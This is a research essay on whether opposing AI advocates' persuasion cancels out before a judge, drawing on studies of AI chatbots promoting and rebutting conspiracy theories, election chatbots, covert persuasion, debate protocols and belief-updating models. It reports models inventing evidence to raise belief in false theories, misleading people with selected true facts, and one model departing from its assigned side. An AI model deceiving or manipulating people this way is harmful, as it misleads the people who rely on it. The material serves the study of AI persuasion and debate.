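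The experiment with the limits shows that using the same kind of AI on both sides is not enough to make them equal. AI persuaders without limits moved people 4.2 points further than AI persuaders with them, about the same as the gap between AI and elite debaters. The coached debaters and the slowed-down AI, which have little else in common, were about equally persuasive. Equal capability therefore has to include equal volume. A committee that gives two human speakers twenty minutes each gets roughly equal volume because people talk at similar speeds. With AI advocates, it would need to limit words, and probably claims too, since one advocate can fit more claims than the other into the same number of words.

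The limits may not have to match exactly. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so one side's advantage depends on the ratio between the two sides' claim counts. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for a doubling and 0.2 points for a 5% difference. On these figures, a small inequality in volume would matter little however much both sides said. But this is a rough calculation from conversations with a single persuader, and the curve may look different for much stronger advocates.

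Having both sides make the same number of claims doesn't help the side with fewer good facts, and may even expose the shortage. David Rand, a social scientist who worked on several of these studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from roughly 80% to 60% when it was instructed to persuade with facts rather than with methods such as storytelling. If one side of a question has 60 good facts and the other has 15, and each makes 37 claims, the second advocate has to repeat itself, pad or invent.

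### The same model for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the same AI model on opposite sides of an argument. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued with them for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the merits heavily favoured the side arguing against them.

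| AI persuader | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, the models had permission to invent evidence, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them. Of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 had a larger effect when promoting a theory than when rebutting one, and Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect when rebutting. Someone who believes in cancellation would hope for this kind of result from rhetoric. But if the pushes and the merits together give the false side as much force as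 the true one, the false side's push must be larger, by enough to offset its worse reasons.

The two sides had similar average effects but were not interchangeable for an individual judge. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Public statements followed a different pattern from private belief. In the fourth experiment, people also drafted a social media post about the theory. Among those who heard the case against it, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, the share who would publicly support it rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people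 are more careful when their reputation is at stake. A committee member has to announce a verdict in public, so two advocates who influence the member's private belief equally could still have unequal effects on the vote.

Speaking order can also make the positions unequal. After people had heard an AI promote a theory, the researchers told them that it might have used false information and had a fresh AI correct its claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correcting AI was in a far better position than the first because it spoke last, had read the whole conversation and the first AI's instructions, and addressed a listener who had already been warned about the first AI.

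### What an honesty rule does to equality

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was about as persuasive as before when arguing against the theories, but lost roughly two-thirds of its effect when arguing for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it never really did so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it kept 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had achieved.

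Applying one rule to both sides thus turned a rough tie into a gap of more than six points in favour of the truth. This is awkward for anyone relying on cancellation, because the rule helped people by making two copies of the same model unequal. It made the contest less like a balance between equal persuaders and more like what AI debate is hoped to be, a contest in which lying is harder than refuting a lie.

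The benefit depends on both advocates following the honesty rule. In separate experiments, an honest GPT-4o arguing against a theory moved people 11.0 points away from it, and one allowed to invent evidence moved them 11.9 points towards it. Willingness to mislead can make up for a weak position, and an advocate gains little by following the rule if its opponent breaks it.

A rule about single claims also doesn't stop an advocate from misleading people with true ones. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, AI promoting a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. An advocate against phasing out animal farming could do the same by giving correct figures for jobs lost in one district and leaving out the new jobs in the next. An opponent can supply the missing figures, which is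 a good reason to have one, but doing so uses up part of the opponent's own word limit.

Some models apply their own version of the rule. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 received the same instructions as the other models, but when assigned to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in about 16%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. If both sides of a hearing used GPT-5.2, the judge would mostly hear arguments for the same side.

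If models refuse to argue for certain positions, their suppliers could tilt a contest even when both sides have equal access, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn. Influence would then pass from the users to the suppliers. Few people would object if the models refused to argue that the Moon landing was a hoax. It would be more serious if the leading models refused to defend livestock farming, or to criticise it, because the supplier would then have settled a moral question before a committee could debate it.

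### Opposing chatbots in three elections

Equal access can produce unequal advocates obviously, through refusal, or without anyone noticing. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots were told to stick to the facts, and another AI rated the accuracy of their claims from 0 to 100. The chatbot for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than the one for Kamala Harris. Chatbots for the right-leaning candidate also scored lower in Canada, by less than 3 points, and in Poland, by about 6.

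The US result does not seem to come from one model or from errors in the checking. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write an opening reply to 400 of the participants, and overall the replies for Trump were about 49 points less accurate. In a separate test, the checker's ratings of news articles agreed with those of professional fact-checkers at least as well as the professionals agreed with each other. On average, a panel of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans endorsed its ratings of all 80 chatbot statements they saw. The gap was also widest at the start of a conversation, falling from roughly 35 points in the first message to 9 in the fourth in the researchers' regression, so a short conversation would have been more lopsided than a long one.

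Arguing for or against something does not by itself create such a gap. When the chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the two sides differed in accuracy by about one point, which could have been chance. Vargiu and Nai attribute the election gaps to imbalances in the models' knowledge. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) relates them to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. Because the same models argued for both candidates, both explanations place the inequality in the material the models had for each one.

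It is unclear whether inaccuracy made the Trump chatbot less persuasive. Waldron reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Science News reports nearly the reverse, with Harris voters moving almost 4 points and Trump voters about 2.3. In both accounts, the same AI system had a larger effect for one candidate than for the other.

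A rule that looks neutral can widen such gaps. In Canada, some chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the effect of Pierre Poilievre's chatbot on voting intentions from about 7 points to 2.5, while Mark Carney's chatbot showed no significant loss. This only suggests that the rule hurt one side more, because a significant drop on one side and a non-significant drop on the other do not prove that the two drops differ. Still, a committee that banned statistics to keep its hearing simple could unintentionally handicap one side.

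### Honesty rules on moral questions

With conspiracy theories, the side with more accurate material was nearly always right, so a rule that favoured accuracy also favoured the right answer. On a moral question, the side with more accurate material may be wrong. An advocate for keeping a promise to someone who has died has few facts to cite, but an honest advocate for breaking it could fill its word limit with accurate, checkable claims about who needs the money and what they would do with it, whether or not breaking the promise is right.

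An honesty rule also covers only part of a moral argument. When Costello and colleagues checked the accuracy of their chatbots, they set aside value judgements, because nobody can look those up. In the hearing on animal farming, a checker could test a claim about how often caged hens break bones, but not the claim that a hen's pain counts for less than a farmer's livelihood. The rule therefore most constrains whichever side needs doubtful facts to make its case, and hardly constrains a side that argues from tradition or principle.

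Many of the most important facts are disputed, such as how much fish suffer when they suffocate. Somebody has to decide whether an advocate may assert that fish suffer intensely, and a strict answer in either direction helps one side. A supplier could go further and train its models to treat some moral claims as true or false. If the supplier judged those claims correctly, the better side would gain an advantage, as it did with the conspiracy theories. If the supplier judged them wrongly, the worse side would gain an advantage that the other advocate could not reliably overcome, however skilled it became.

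## Whether opposing arguments subtract from each other

Even when two advocates match in skill, volume and material, their effects cancel only if those effects are additive, meaning that each argument shifts the judge by the same amount regardless of what else the judge hears. If slaughterhouse footage adds 1 to a judge's log-odds, for example, it adds 1 whether the judge sees it before the figures on farm incomes, after them, or without them.

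### The choice of scale

Whether effects add can depend on the scale used to measure them. A judge who is 80% confident that the country should phase out animal farming would move to 92% after a push of +1 in log-odds, and to 60% after a push of −1. The pushes are the same size in log-odds, but one moves the judge 12 percentage points and the other 20. A researcher who tested each advocate alone and measured the effects in percentage points would conclude that the opponent of a phase-out was much stronger.

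Advocates can also look evenly matched when they are not. Suppose a judge starts at 80%, and each advocate, tested alone, moves the judge by 12 points, one to 92% and the other to 68%. If their effects add in log-odds, a judge who hears both ends at 86% rather than 80%.

If a single judge starts at 80%, hears both advocates and is still at 80%, the net effect is zero on any scale. An average across judges, however, can be zero on one scale but not on another. If two judges start at 80%, and one moves up by 1 in log-odds while the other moves down by 1, their average log-odds stay the same but their average confidence falls to 76%. Most persuasion experiments report average changes in points or standard deviations, so an average change of zero after a two-sided hearing could be nonzero on another scale, and a small average change might come from the units alone.

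### The advantage of replying

Suppose each advocate has time for one argument. Advocate A, who favours a phase-out, can cite animal suffering or climate change. Advocate B can cite farmers' livelihoods or question whether farm animals feel much pain. The table shows the judge's final confidence in a phase-out.

| | B argues from livelihoods | B questions animals' pain |
|---|---|---|
| A argues from suffering | 0.7 | 0.4 |
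| A argues from climate | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Doubts about pain answer the argument from suffering well but don't address the argument from climate. If A speaks first and chooses suffering, B questions the pain and the judge ends at 0.4. If A chooses climate, B talks about livelihoods and the judge ends at 0.3. A therefore chooses suffering. If B speaks first, A can reply to livelihoods with suffering, for 0.7, or to doubts about pain with climate, for 0.8. B therefore chooses livelihoods, and the judge ends at 0.7. Speaking second moves the result 30 points in an advocate's favor here, although the advocates, the arguments and the judge are the same in both cases.

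The committee could have both advocates submit their arguments in writing at the same time, so that neither goes first. Each then does best by choosing at random, with A picking suffering five times in eight and B picking each argument half the time. The judge's confidence averages 0.55, but any one hearing ends at 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on which arguments the advocates pick.

None of this happens when the effects are additive. Suppose the judge starts at log-odds of 0, A's two arguments are worth 1 and 2, and B's are worth 0.5 and 1.5.

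| Final log-odds | B uses the weaker argument | B uses the stronger argument |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the weaker argument | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A uses the stronger argument | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each advocate should use their stronger argument whatever the other does, so the judge ends at log-odds of 0.5, or a probability of 62%, whoever goes first. Knowing the opponent's choice doesn't help, because it never changes the best reply.

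No change of units can make the table about suffering and climate additive. For A, suffering works better than climate against the livelihoods argument but worse against doubts about pain. In an additive table, the same argument would work better against both, and rescaling can change the size of a difference but can't reverse it.

### Debate as a choice of what to reveal

Kovařík and Carey found the same advantage in a model they call feature debate. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know the whole list. Each names an answer, and then they take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time, with N turns each. The judge starts with accurate prior probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule. A debater scores higher the closer their own answer is to the judge's final estimate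 and the further their opponent's answer is from it.

A persuader gains nothing by lying, since the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. Persuaders can still choose which features to reveal, but the judge treats those features as if they had been picked at random.

In this model the second speaker never does worse than the first, and often does better. For example, the judge's final estimate might be 0.4 when the debater who wants a high number speaks first, and 0.7 when that debater speaks second. If the speakers draw lots for the order, every answer between those two estimates is equally good for the debaters. Some answer that a perfect debater might give must then miss the truth by at least 0.15, whatever the truth is. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order as a practical test. If the result changes a good deal, the debate is probably a poor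 guide to the truth.

Passing the test proves less, because a debate can reach the wrong answer in both orders. The test could also detect other effects of order. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring and framing may favour whoever speaks first in a real debate, and AI judges can be biased towards the second speaker.

When the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater has time to reveal them all alone, and the judge reaches the truth. With just one more relevant feature, the judge can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which this happens.

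In an unfair question, one side needs more arguments than the other. Suppose two debaters get ten turns each to argue over whether a farming system treats hens acceptably at all twelve stages from hatching to slaughter. The claim is true, but the judge starts by giving each stage a 50% chance of being acceptable. After the honest debater has shown that ten stages are acceptable, the judge's confidence in the claim is still only 25%. The opponent only has to talk about something else. Swapping the order would not reveal the problem, because the judge ends at 25% either way.

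On an unstable question, the last argument can still change the outcome. In the mathematical version, the answer depends on whether the number of features with a certain value is odd or even, so each additional feature with that value flips it. If the judge always expects to find no more of them, each one that turns up makes the judge confident of the opposite answer. A chain of rebuttals can feel like this: a study finds that caged hens are stressed, a critic shows that the instrument was faulty, and a reanalysis shows that the fault made no difference. Additivity fails completely on such questions, because the same information can move the judge toward either answer, depending on what came before.

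The third kind involves distraction. The debaters can reveal an unlikely problem with the true answer, or an equally unlikely fact that fixes the problem. Neither affects the judge's estimate until someone mentions it. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to present the fix, or several turns if the fix has several parts. The fix is useful only as a reply. Even with equal word limits, a dishonest advocate could therefore use up much more of an honest opponent's time than of its own.

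### Independent evidence and limited attention

Arguments do add in the case described earlier, where the pieces of evidence are statistically independent given the answer, meaning that someone who knew the answer could not use one piece to predict another. The order of speaking then doesn't affect the result, and the debaters have only one best answer.

A judge can stop such a debate early. Suppose both advocates present their strongest evidence first, the one who is behind has just made a point worth 0.1, and each has five turns left. That advocate can add at most 0.5, so if the gap is wider than that, the rest of the debate cannot change who wins.

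Kovařík and Carey think that weighing pros and cons, as when choosing a car, is often close to adding and subtracting independent arguments. Moral arguments are often further from this, because many of them rest on the same premise. An advocate might describe hens in cages, sows in crates and fish suffocating on deck, and a judge who treated these as independent might give each 0.5, for a total of 1.5. But all three assume that animal pain matters a good deal, so they all weaken if the opponent persuades the judge that it matters little. The value of that reply depends on how many of the three the judge has heard.

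Additivity is sufficient for a good result in this model, but not necessary. In another version, the judge has limited attention, and each argument reveals only whether a feature lies in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. Features may interact, but the answer cannot jump. The most important feature can account for up to half of the possible variation in the answer, the next for up to a quarter, and so on. Under these assumptions, Kovařík and Carey calculate that the error is at most 31% of the full range after six arguments each, 11% after fifteen and about 0.1% after ninety-one.

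The debate comes close to the truth because late arguments can't matter much. But someone has to know the arguments' weights in advance, and on a moral question the weights are usually part of the dispute. For example, whether fish feel pain could matter more than everything else in the debate, because people kill so many of them.

### Whether people who disagree respond alike

The best evidence for something like additivity comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) that people with very different views respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, Americans read either nothing or an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%, then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. About 1,000 came from an online labour market, and a separate sample consisted of journalists,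 lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals. Republicans and Democrats started more than a point apart in the online sample and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. In both samples, both parties moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

The 2021 draft of Coppock's book draws on 23 survey experiments. An article, advertisement or research summary typically has a small effect, around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the experiments in the book shows a backlash, where an argument drives its opponents further away. Coppock distinguishes backlash from dislike of the person arguing. In one of his imagined cases, a progressive quarrels with an uncle over immigration at Thanksgiving and comes away liking him far less but slightly more open to spending on border security. A judge may likewise resent an advocate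 and still move towards its side.

Additivity concerns how several messages together affect one person. Parallel persuasion, which concerns how one message affects many people, gives it some support. Suppose A's footage moves a judge from 40% to 50%. If people who start at 50% respond to B's argument in the same way as people who start at 40%, then the judge's new position is no reason to expect B's argument to work differently. But the judge has also seen the footage, unlike someone who was at 50% all along. Coppock's comparison between groups provides little evidence about whether the footage itself makes B's argument sound callous or irrelevant.

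The effects of AI persuasion appear less parallel across groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found an average effect of 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 points for people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Part of this gap could come from the scale, since people who already agree have little room to move up. Coppock makes the general point that two groups' answers can change by different amounts even when their underlying attitudes change equally.

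The type of message also matters. Baxter-King (2025) compared information, guidance and endorsements. One test measured how information about how contagious people with COVID-19 are affected intentions to get a booster shot. When information and guidance had an effect, they moved both parties by similar amounts. Endorsements sometimes moved the parties further apart, depending on how people felt about the endorser, and sometimes reduced support overall. An advocate who cites the number of hens in cages may therefore affect a committee more predictably than one who reports that a well-known activist or a farmers' union is on its side.

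### Arguments that change the effect of other arguments

Political scientists have tested competing frames, which are different ways of presenting the same issue. For example, a limit on building can be described as protecting green space or as harming the local economy. Earlier experiments mostly showed people one frame or none and found strong effects. Later experiments tested adults and college students on two issues, managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, using a strong and a weak frame for each side. Competition changed the frames' influence but did not remove it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it.

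The first finding is compatible with additivity, since subtracting a weak frame's effect from a strong one's leaves a remainder. The second is harder to fit, because if each exposure added a fixed amount, enough repetitions of a weak argument would match a strong one. A committee that judged balance by counting how often each side made its case could therefore hold a very uneven hearing.

Warnings are a clearer case of interaction. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) described earlier, each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning about political bias cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants who had read it pushed back more and engaged less receptively. The warning contained no argument about the economic question, so it worked entirely by changing the effect of another message, which additivity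 rules out.

Warning a judge about the other side's funding could help whoever speaks first in a hearing. Suppose each side's argument pushes the judge's log-odds by 1, and A begins by saying that a meat company pays for B. If the warning reduces B's push by 28%, A has a net push of 0.28, which moves an undecided judge to 57% in A's favor before considering the merits. If each push is 20, the same reduction gives A a net push of 5.6, and the judge is over 99% confident in A's side. B can attack A's funding in turn, but the judge has already heard A's argument and may not discount it as much. B may also gain from replying last, but that advantage need not equal A's advantage from warning first.

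It is less clear what a warning has to contain. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave randomly chosen people a general warning before a conversation with an AI that tried to change their views, and found that the warning helped protect them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 points less than in the standard version, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't clearly contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, because a 28% cut in the AI's effect would have been about 3 points here, and the margin of error allowed for a cut of up to 6 points.

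In a related technique that psychologists call inoculation, people hear a weakened version of an argument together with a rebuttal, and are then more resistant to the full version. *Poison Parasite Counter* (Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues) describes a variant for use against opponents who repeat their message often. A strong counter-message appears once, inside a close copy of the rival's advertisement, and the real advertisement later reminds people of it. Suppose B keeps returning to a picture of a family farm, and A shows the judge the same picture once with the sheds behind the farmhouse in view. Each time B uses the picture after that, it may help A by reminding the judge of the sheds.

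If the effects of opposing arguments were additive, the right correction would remove exactly the belief that a false claim had added. Real corrections can remove too little or too much. Misinformation sometimes continues to influence people who accept that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, however, correcting an AI's case for a conspiracy theory reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. A correction is also useless to someone who never heard the claim, and may introduce them to it.

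### Whether one side's claims add up

Additivity also applies to arguments on the same side. The *Levers* study has the largest body of evidence, with 76,977 British participants, 707 political issues and 466,769 checkable claims. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Instructing them to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties a position to values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on a sympathetic exchange of experiences. These results may not carry over to a debate about values, but they don't support the idea that appeals to values are an AI's most powerful tool.

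Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. If the effects of claims simply added up at that rate, the 5.6 claims in the average conversation would account for only 1.7 of the 9.4 points it moved people. Either the first few claims persuade far more than later ones, or much of the effect comes from something other than the number of claims.

The number of claims accounts for more of the persuasive effect over a higher range. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would make 22.1 claims and move people 15.9 points. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for about 5 of the additional 6.5 points. On the logarithmic curve that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to their data, each further claim adds less than the one before, with the thirteenth adding about 0.3 points and the thirty-eighth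 about 0.1.

All of these figures compare conditions that differed in more than the number of claims. *Just the Facts* provides a more direct check, because it told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while remaining persuasive. The number of words fell by half, and the number of claims fell from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version, and the margin of error allows for a reduction in the effect of only about 1.5 points. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI was told to argue without evidence. Facts seem to matter a good deal in these conversations, but the AI could drop a third of them without becoming noticeably less persuasive.

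Diminishing returns alone do not prevent cancellation. If both sides make the same number of claims and their claims follow the same curve, their totals still subtract to zero. Cancellation can fail if the two sides share the judge's limited attention, so that B's twentieth claim makes the judge forget A's third. Experiments with a single persuader can't detect this effect.

*Levers* also found that conversations with an AI were more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. In a conversation, the AI can respond to what the person has just said. This probably also makes its arguments less additive, because a reply to a doubt is most persuasive to someone who has that doubt. If an opposing advocate has just created the doubt, the reply's effect depends on the opponent's success.

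### Small pushes over eight weeks

Advocates can make their case over many conversations, and small shifts could add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation.

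On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was about eleven times as effective when measured in standard deviations and about twenty times when measured in percentage points, so the size of the contrast depends on the scale.

The experiment shows that this form of covert persuasion had a very small total effect, 0.034 standard deviations. It doesn't show whether small pushes accumulate, because the total depends on how often the policy came up, how strongly the chatbot argued each time and how much of each push lasted. Suppose the policy came up once a week, for eight pushes in all. If the pushes added up and none faded, each was worth about 0.004 standard deviations. If they added up but each lost half its strength every ten days, the eight together would equal about two and a half fresh pushes, and each would have been worth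 about 0.013 when fresh. The result would also fit pushes that don't accumulate at all, if the last one alone was worth 0.034.

The difference between the groups is probably due less to secrecy than to the open conversation containing far more argument, all of it recent and about the policy. *Just the Facts* found that people who knew the AI was trying to persuade them still changed their minds by a similar amount. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through open persuasion. But a judge has agreed to sit through it, so the larger figure is the better guide to persuasion in a hearing.

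Persuasive effects also fade, which is a further problem for subtraction. Coppock reports that a third to a half of an effect remains after ten days, and the *Levers* study found 36% to 42% remaining after a month. Suppose A addresses the committee on the first of the month, B on the eleventh, and the vote follows immediately. If each push starts at 1 and half of A's has faded by the vote, the two sum to −0.5. The merits were worth +0.5 in the earlier illustration, so the delay alone would cancel them and produce a tie. Closing statements on the same day would remove part of this difference, but only if they can restore in a few minutes what the committee forgot over ten days.

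### What a direct test would need

Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, put one person in a conversation with two AI agents, a persuader and a fellow listener. The person's attitude changed more when the AI listener accepted the persuader's arguments and less when it held out. An AI that stays unconvinced can therefore weaken another AI's effect. An opposing advocate may do the same by visibly refusing to concede, regardless of the arguments it makes.

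In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges saw debates between two opposed AI advocates, but comparing the judges' accuracy before and after a debate measures only the advocates' joint effect. A test of additivity needs at least four groups: people who hear neither advocate, only advocate A, only advocate B, or both. If the effects add, the change in the group that hears both equals the sum of the changes produced by A alone and by B alone. Splitting that group by speaking order would also test for order effects.

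Such a test needs many more people than a test of one advocate. Suppose each advocate alone moves people by 0.36 standard deviations, as Kalla's open conversation did, and the interaction is half that size. About 240 people would give an 80% chance of detecting one advocate's effect, but detecting the interaction would take about 3,900. If each advocate's effect were 0.1, which Coppock considers typical, detecting the interaction would take about 50,000. Political scientists ran a three-wave experiment with news articles on legalising marijuana, starting with 7,385 people, and concluded that a properly powered test of whether such effects accumulate was virtually infeasible.

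Because AI persuaders have larger effects than articles, researchers can now test additivity with smaller samples than several existing AI studies used. They would have to choose the scale in advance, since an interaction measured in percentage points may disappear when measured in log-odds. They would also need more than one pair of arguments, because additivity may depend on what the two sides argue about. The effects might come close to adding when an advocate for a phase-out talks about climate and an opponent talks about livelihoods, but not when both argue over whether hens feel pain.

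## How a judge turns opposing arguments into a verdict

The cancellation argument assumes that the judge only adds up what the two advocates have said. Adding is correct only under certain conditions, and people often follow other rules. Under some of those rules, equally strong persuasion cancels out, but the verdict also reflects less of the merits of the case. Under others, equally strong persuasion leads the judge to decide for the side they already favoured.

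### Ten arguments from one source

A judge who follows Bayes' rule can add the arguments' log-likelihood ratios only if the arguments are independent given the truth. Suppose a study finds that caged hens are in chronic pain, and this finding is three times as likely if they are in pain as it is if they aren't. The study's log-likelihood ratio is then log 3, or about 1.1. Advocate A cites the study, a newspaper article about it, a charity's leaflet that quotes the article, and seven other items that all go back to the same study. A judge who treats the ten items as independent gets a total of 11.

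For two pieces of evidence, the correct sum is

log LR(both) = log LR(first) + log LR(second, given the first)

where LR is the likelihood ratio. Anyone who knows what the study found can predict what the article will say, whether or not the hens are in pain. Given the study, the article's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. All ten items together are worth 1.1.

Suppose Advocate B has three independent studies, each as strong as A's but pointing the other way, for a total of −3.3. An undecided judge who counts correctly ends at −2.2, or 10% confidence that the hens are in pain. A judge who counts A's items separately ends at +7.7, or more than 99.9%.

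When studies are partly dependent, further agreement between them can make a judge less confident. Suppose ten laboratories each run a study with the same instrument, and there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and reports pain in every hen. If the instrument works, each study has a 75% chance of finding pain when the hens are in pain and a 25% chance when they aren't. An undecided judge should then be 70% confident that the hens are in pain after one positive study and 81% confident after three out of three, but only 60% confident after ten out of ten, because a working instrument would be unlikely to produce such perfect agreement. A judge who simply adds the studies up would become more confident with each one.

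An AI advocate can easily reword one source ten times, and so can its opponent. If the judge overcounts both sides' evidence by the same factor, equal cases still cancel, and an undecided judge still reaches the right verdict on unequal ones, though with far too much confidence. The verdict can be wrong when one side's evidence is easier to repeat. In moral arguments, the common source is often a premise. For example, arguments about cages, crates and suffocating fish all depend on how much animal pain matters. A shared intuition like this is harder for a judge to trace than a shared study, which footnotes can identify.

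### Adding and averaging

People may average arguments rather than add them up. In the psychologist Norman Anderson's information integration theory, a person gives each piece of information a value and a weight and then combines them, often by averaging. *Bayesian models of cognition*, a university course text, explains that a judge who adds up evidence gives each source a weight of 1, while a judge who averages gives the sources weights that sum to 1.

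Suppose an advocate makes two arguments of strength 6, which sum to 12 and average 6. A third argument of strength 2 raises the sum to 14 but lowers the average to 4.7, so it helps the advocate if the judge adds the strengths and hurts if the judge averages them.

*Too much information* (2012), a news report on research by Kimberlee Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz, says that people judging bundles of music, hotel advertisements and scholarships valued the whole less when something mildly good was added to something very good. The paper's abstract, quoted in the blog post *We Add Near, Average Far*, reports that across seven studies presenters did not expect this and included every favourable item they had. An AI advocate that learned from judges' reactions would probably stop making this mistake. It would then leave out moderately good reasons that the judge ought to have heard.

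When a judge averages the strength of arguments, adding a weak argument can help or hurt an advocate, depending on how the judge takes the average. Suppose A and B each have two arguments of strength 6, and A adds one of strength 2. If the judge averages all the arguments together, counting B's as negative, the average rises from 0 to 0.4, which helps A. If the judge averages each side's arguments separately and then compares the two, A's average falls to 4.7 while B's stays at 6, so A loses.

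The second kind of judge also ignores how many good arguments each side has. If A has ten arguments of strength 6 and B has two of the same strength, the cases tie. The two sides' pushes cancel, but the verdict doesn't reflect A's advantage on the merits.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, which doesn't fit pure averaging. Anderson's model can account for this by including the person's initial impression in the average. If that impression is 0 and has the same weight as one argument, then two arguments of strength 6 give 4, three give 4.5 and ten give about 5.5. Each additional argument of equal strength raises the average by less, while adding an argument of strength 2 to the first two lowers it from 4 to 3.5.

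*Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972) provides direct evidence against both simple rules for moral judgements. Students rated how wrong it would be to do two things, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog. If they had added, or averaged with fixed weights, replacing a mild act with a serious one would have changed the rating by the same amount whatever the other act was. But for 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment, the change was smaller when the other act was already serious. Pairs were rated closer to the worse act than an average would put them. The students were combining two wrongs rather than opposing arguments, but the result suggests that one appalling piece of footage could leave a judge less responsive to everything else on the list.

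### Adjusting a belief one argument at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model describes a person who revises a belief after each item. The belief S runs from 0 to 1, and each item has a strength s between −1 and +1. In the version for evaluating a claim, with the person fully sensitive to evidence, the rule is

- for a supporting item: new S = S + (1 − S) × s
- for an opposing item: new S = S − S × |s|

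An opposing item removes a fraction of the current belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. In another version, for estimating a quantity, the person moves part of the way from the current belief towards the value the new item suggests, which amounts to averaging the two.

Suppose A and B each have one argument of strength 0.6, and an undecided judge starts at 0.5. A's argument moves the judge to 0.8, and B's then moves the judge to 0.32. In the reverse order, the judge ends at 0.68. The equal arguments don't cancel, and the judge favors whichever side argued last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this prediction and found that later items had more influence when the evidence conflicted, even after participants received training. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reviews the same tendency in human ratings of guilt.

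In this model, hearing both arguments can also erase most of the difference between two judges' starting views. If one judge starts at 90% and another at 10%, and both hear A and then B, they end at 38% and 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 12. A judge who added log-odds would end where they started, because the two arguments are equally strong and on opposite sides. The belief-adjustment judge is open-minded in a sense, but gives up a strong opinion after hearing two arguments that offset each other.

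### Weighing arguments by whether one agrees with them

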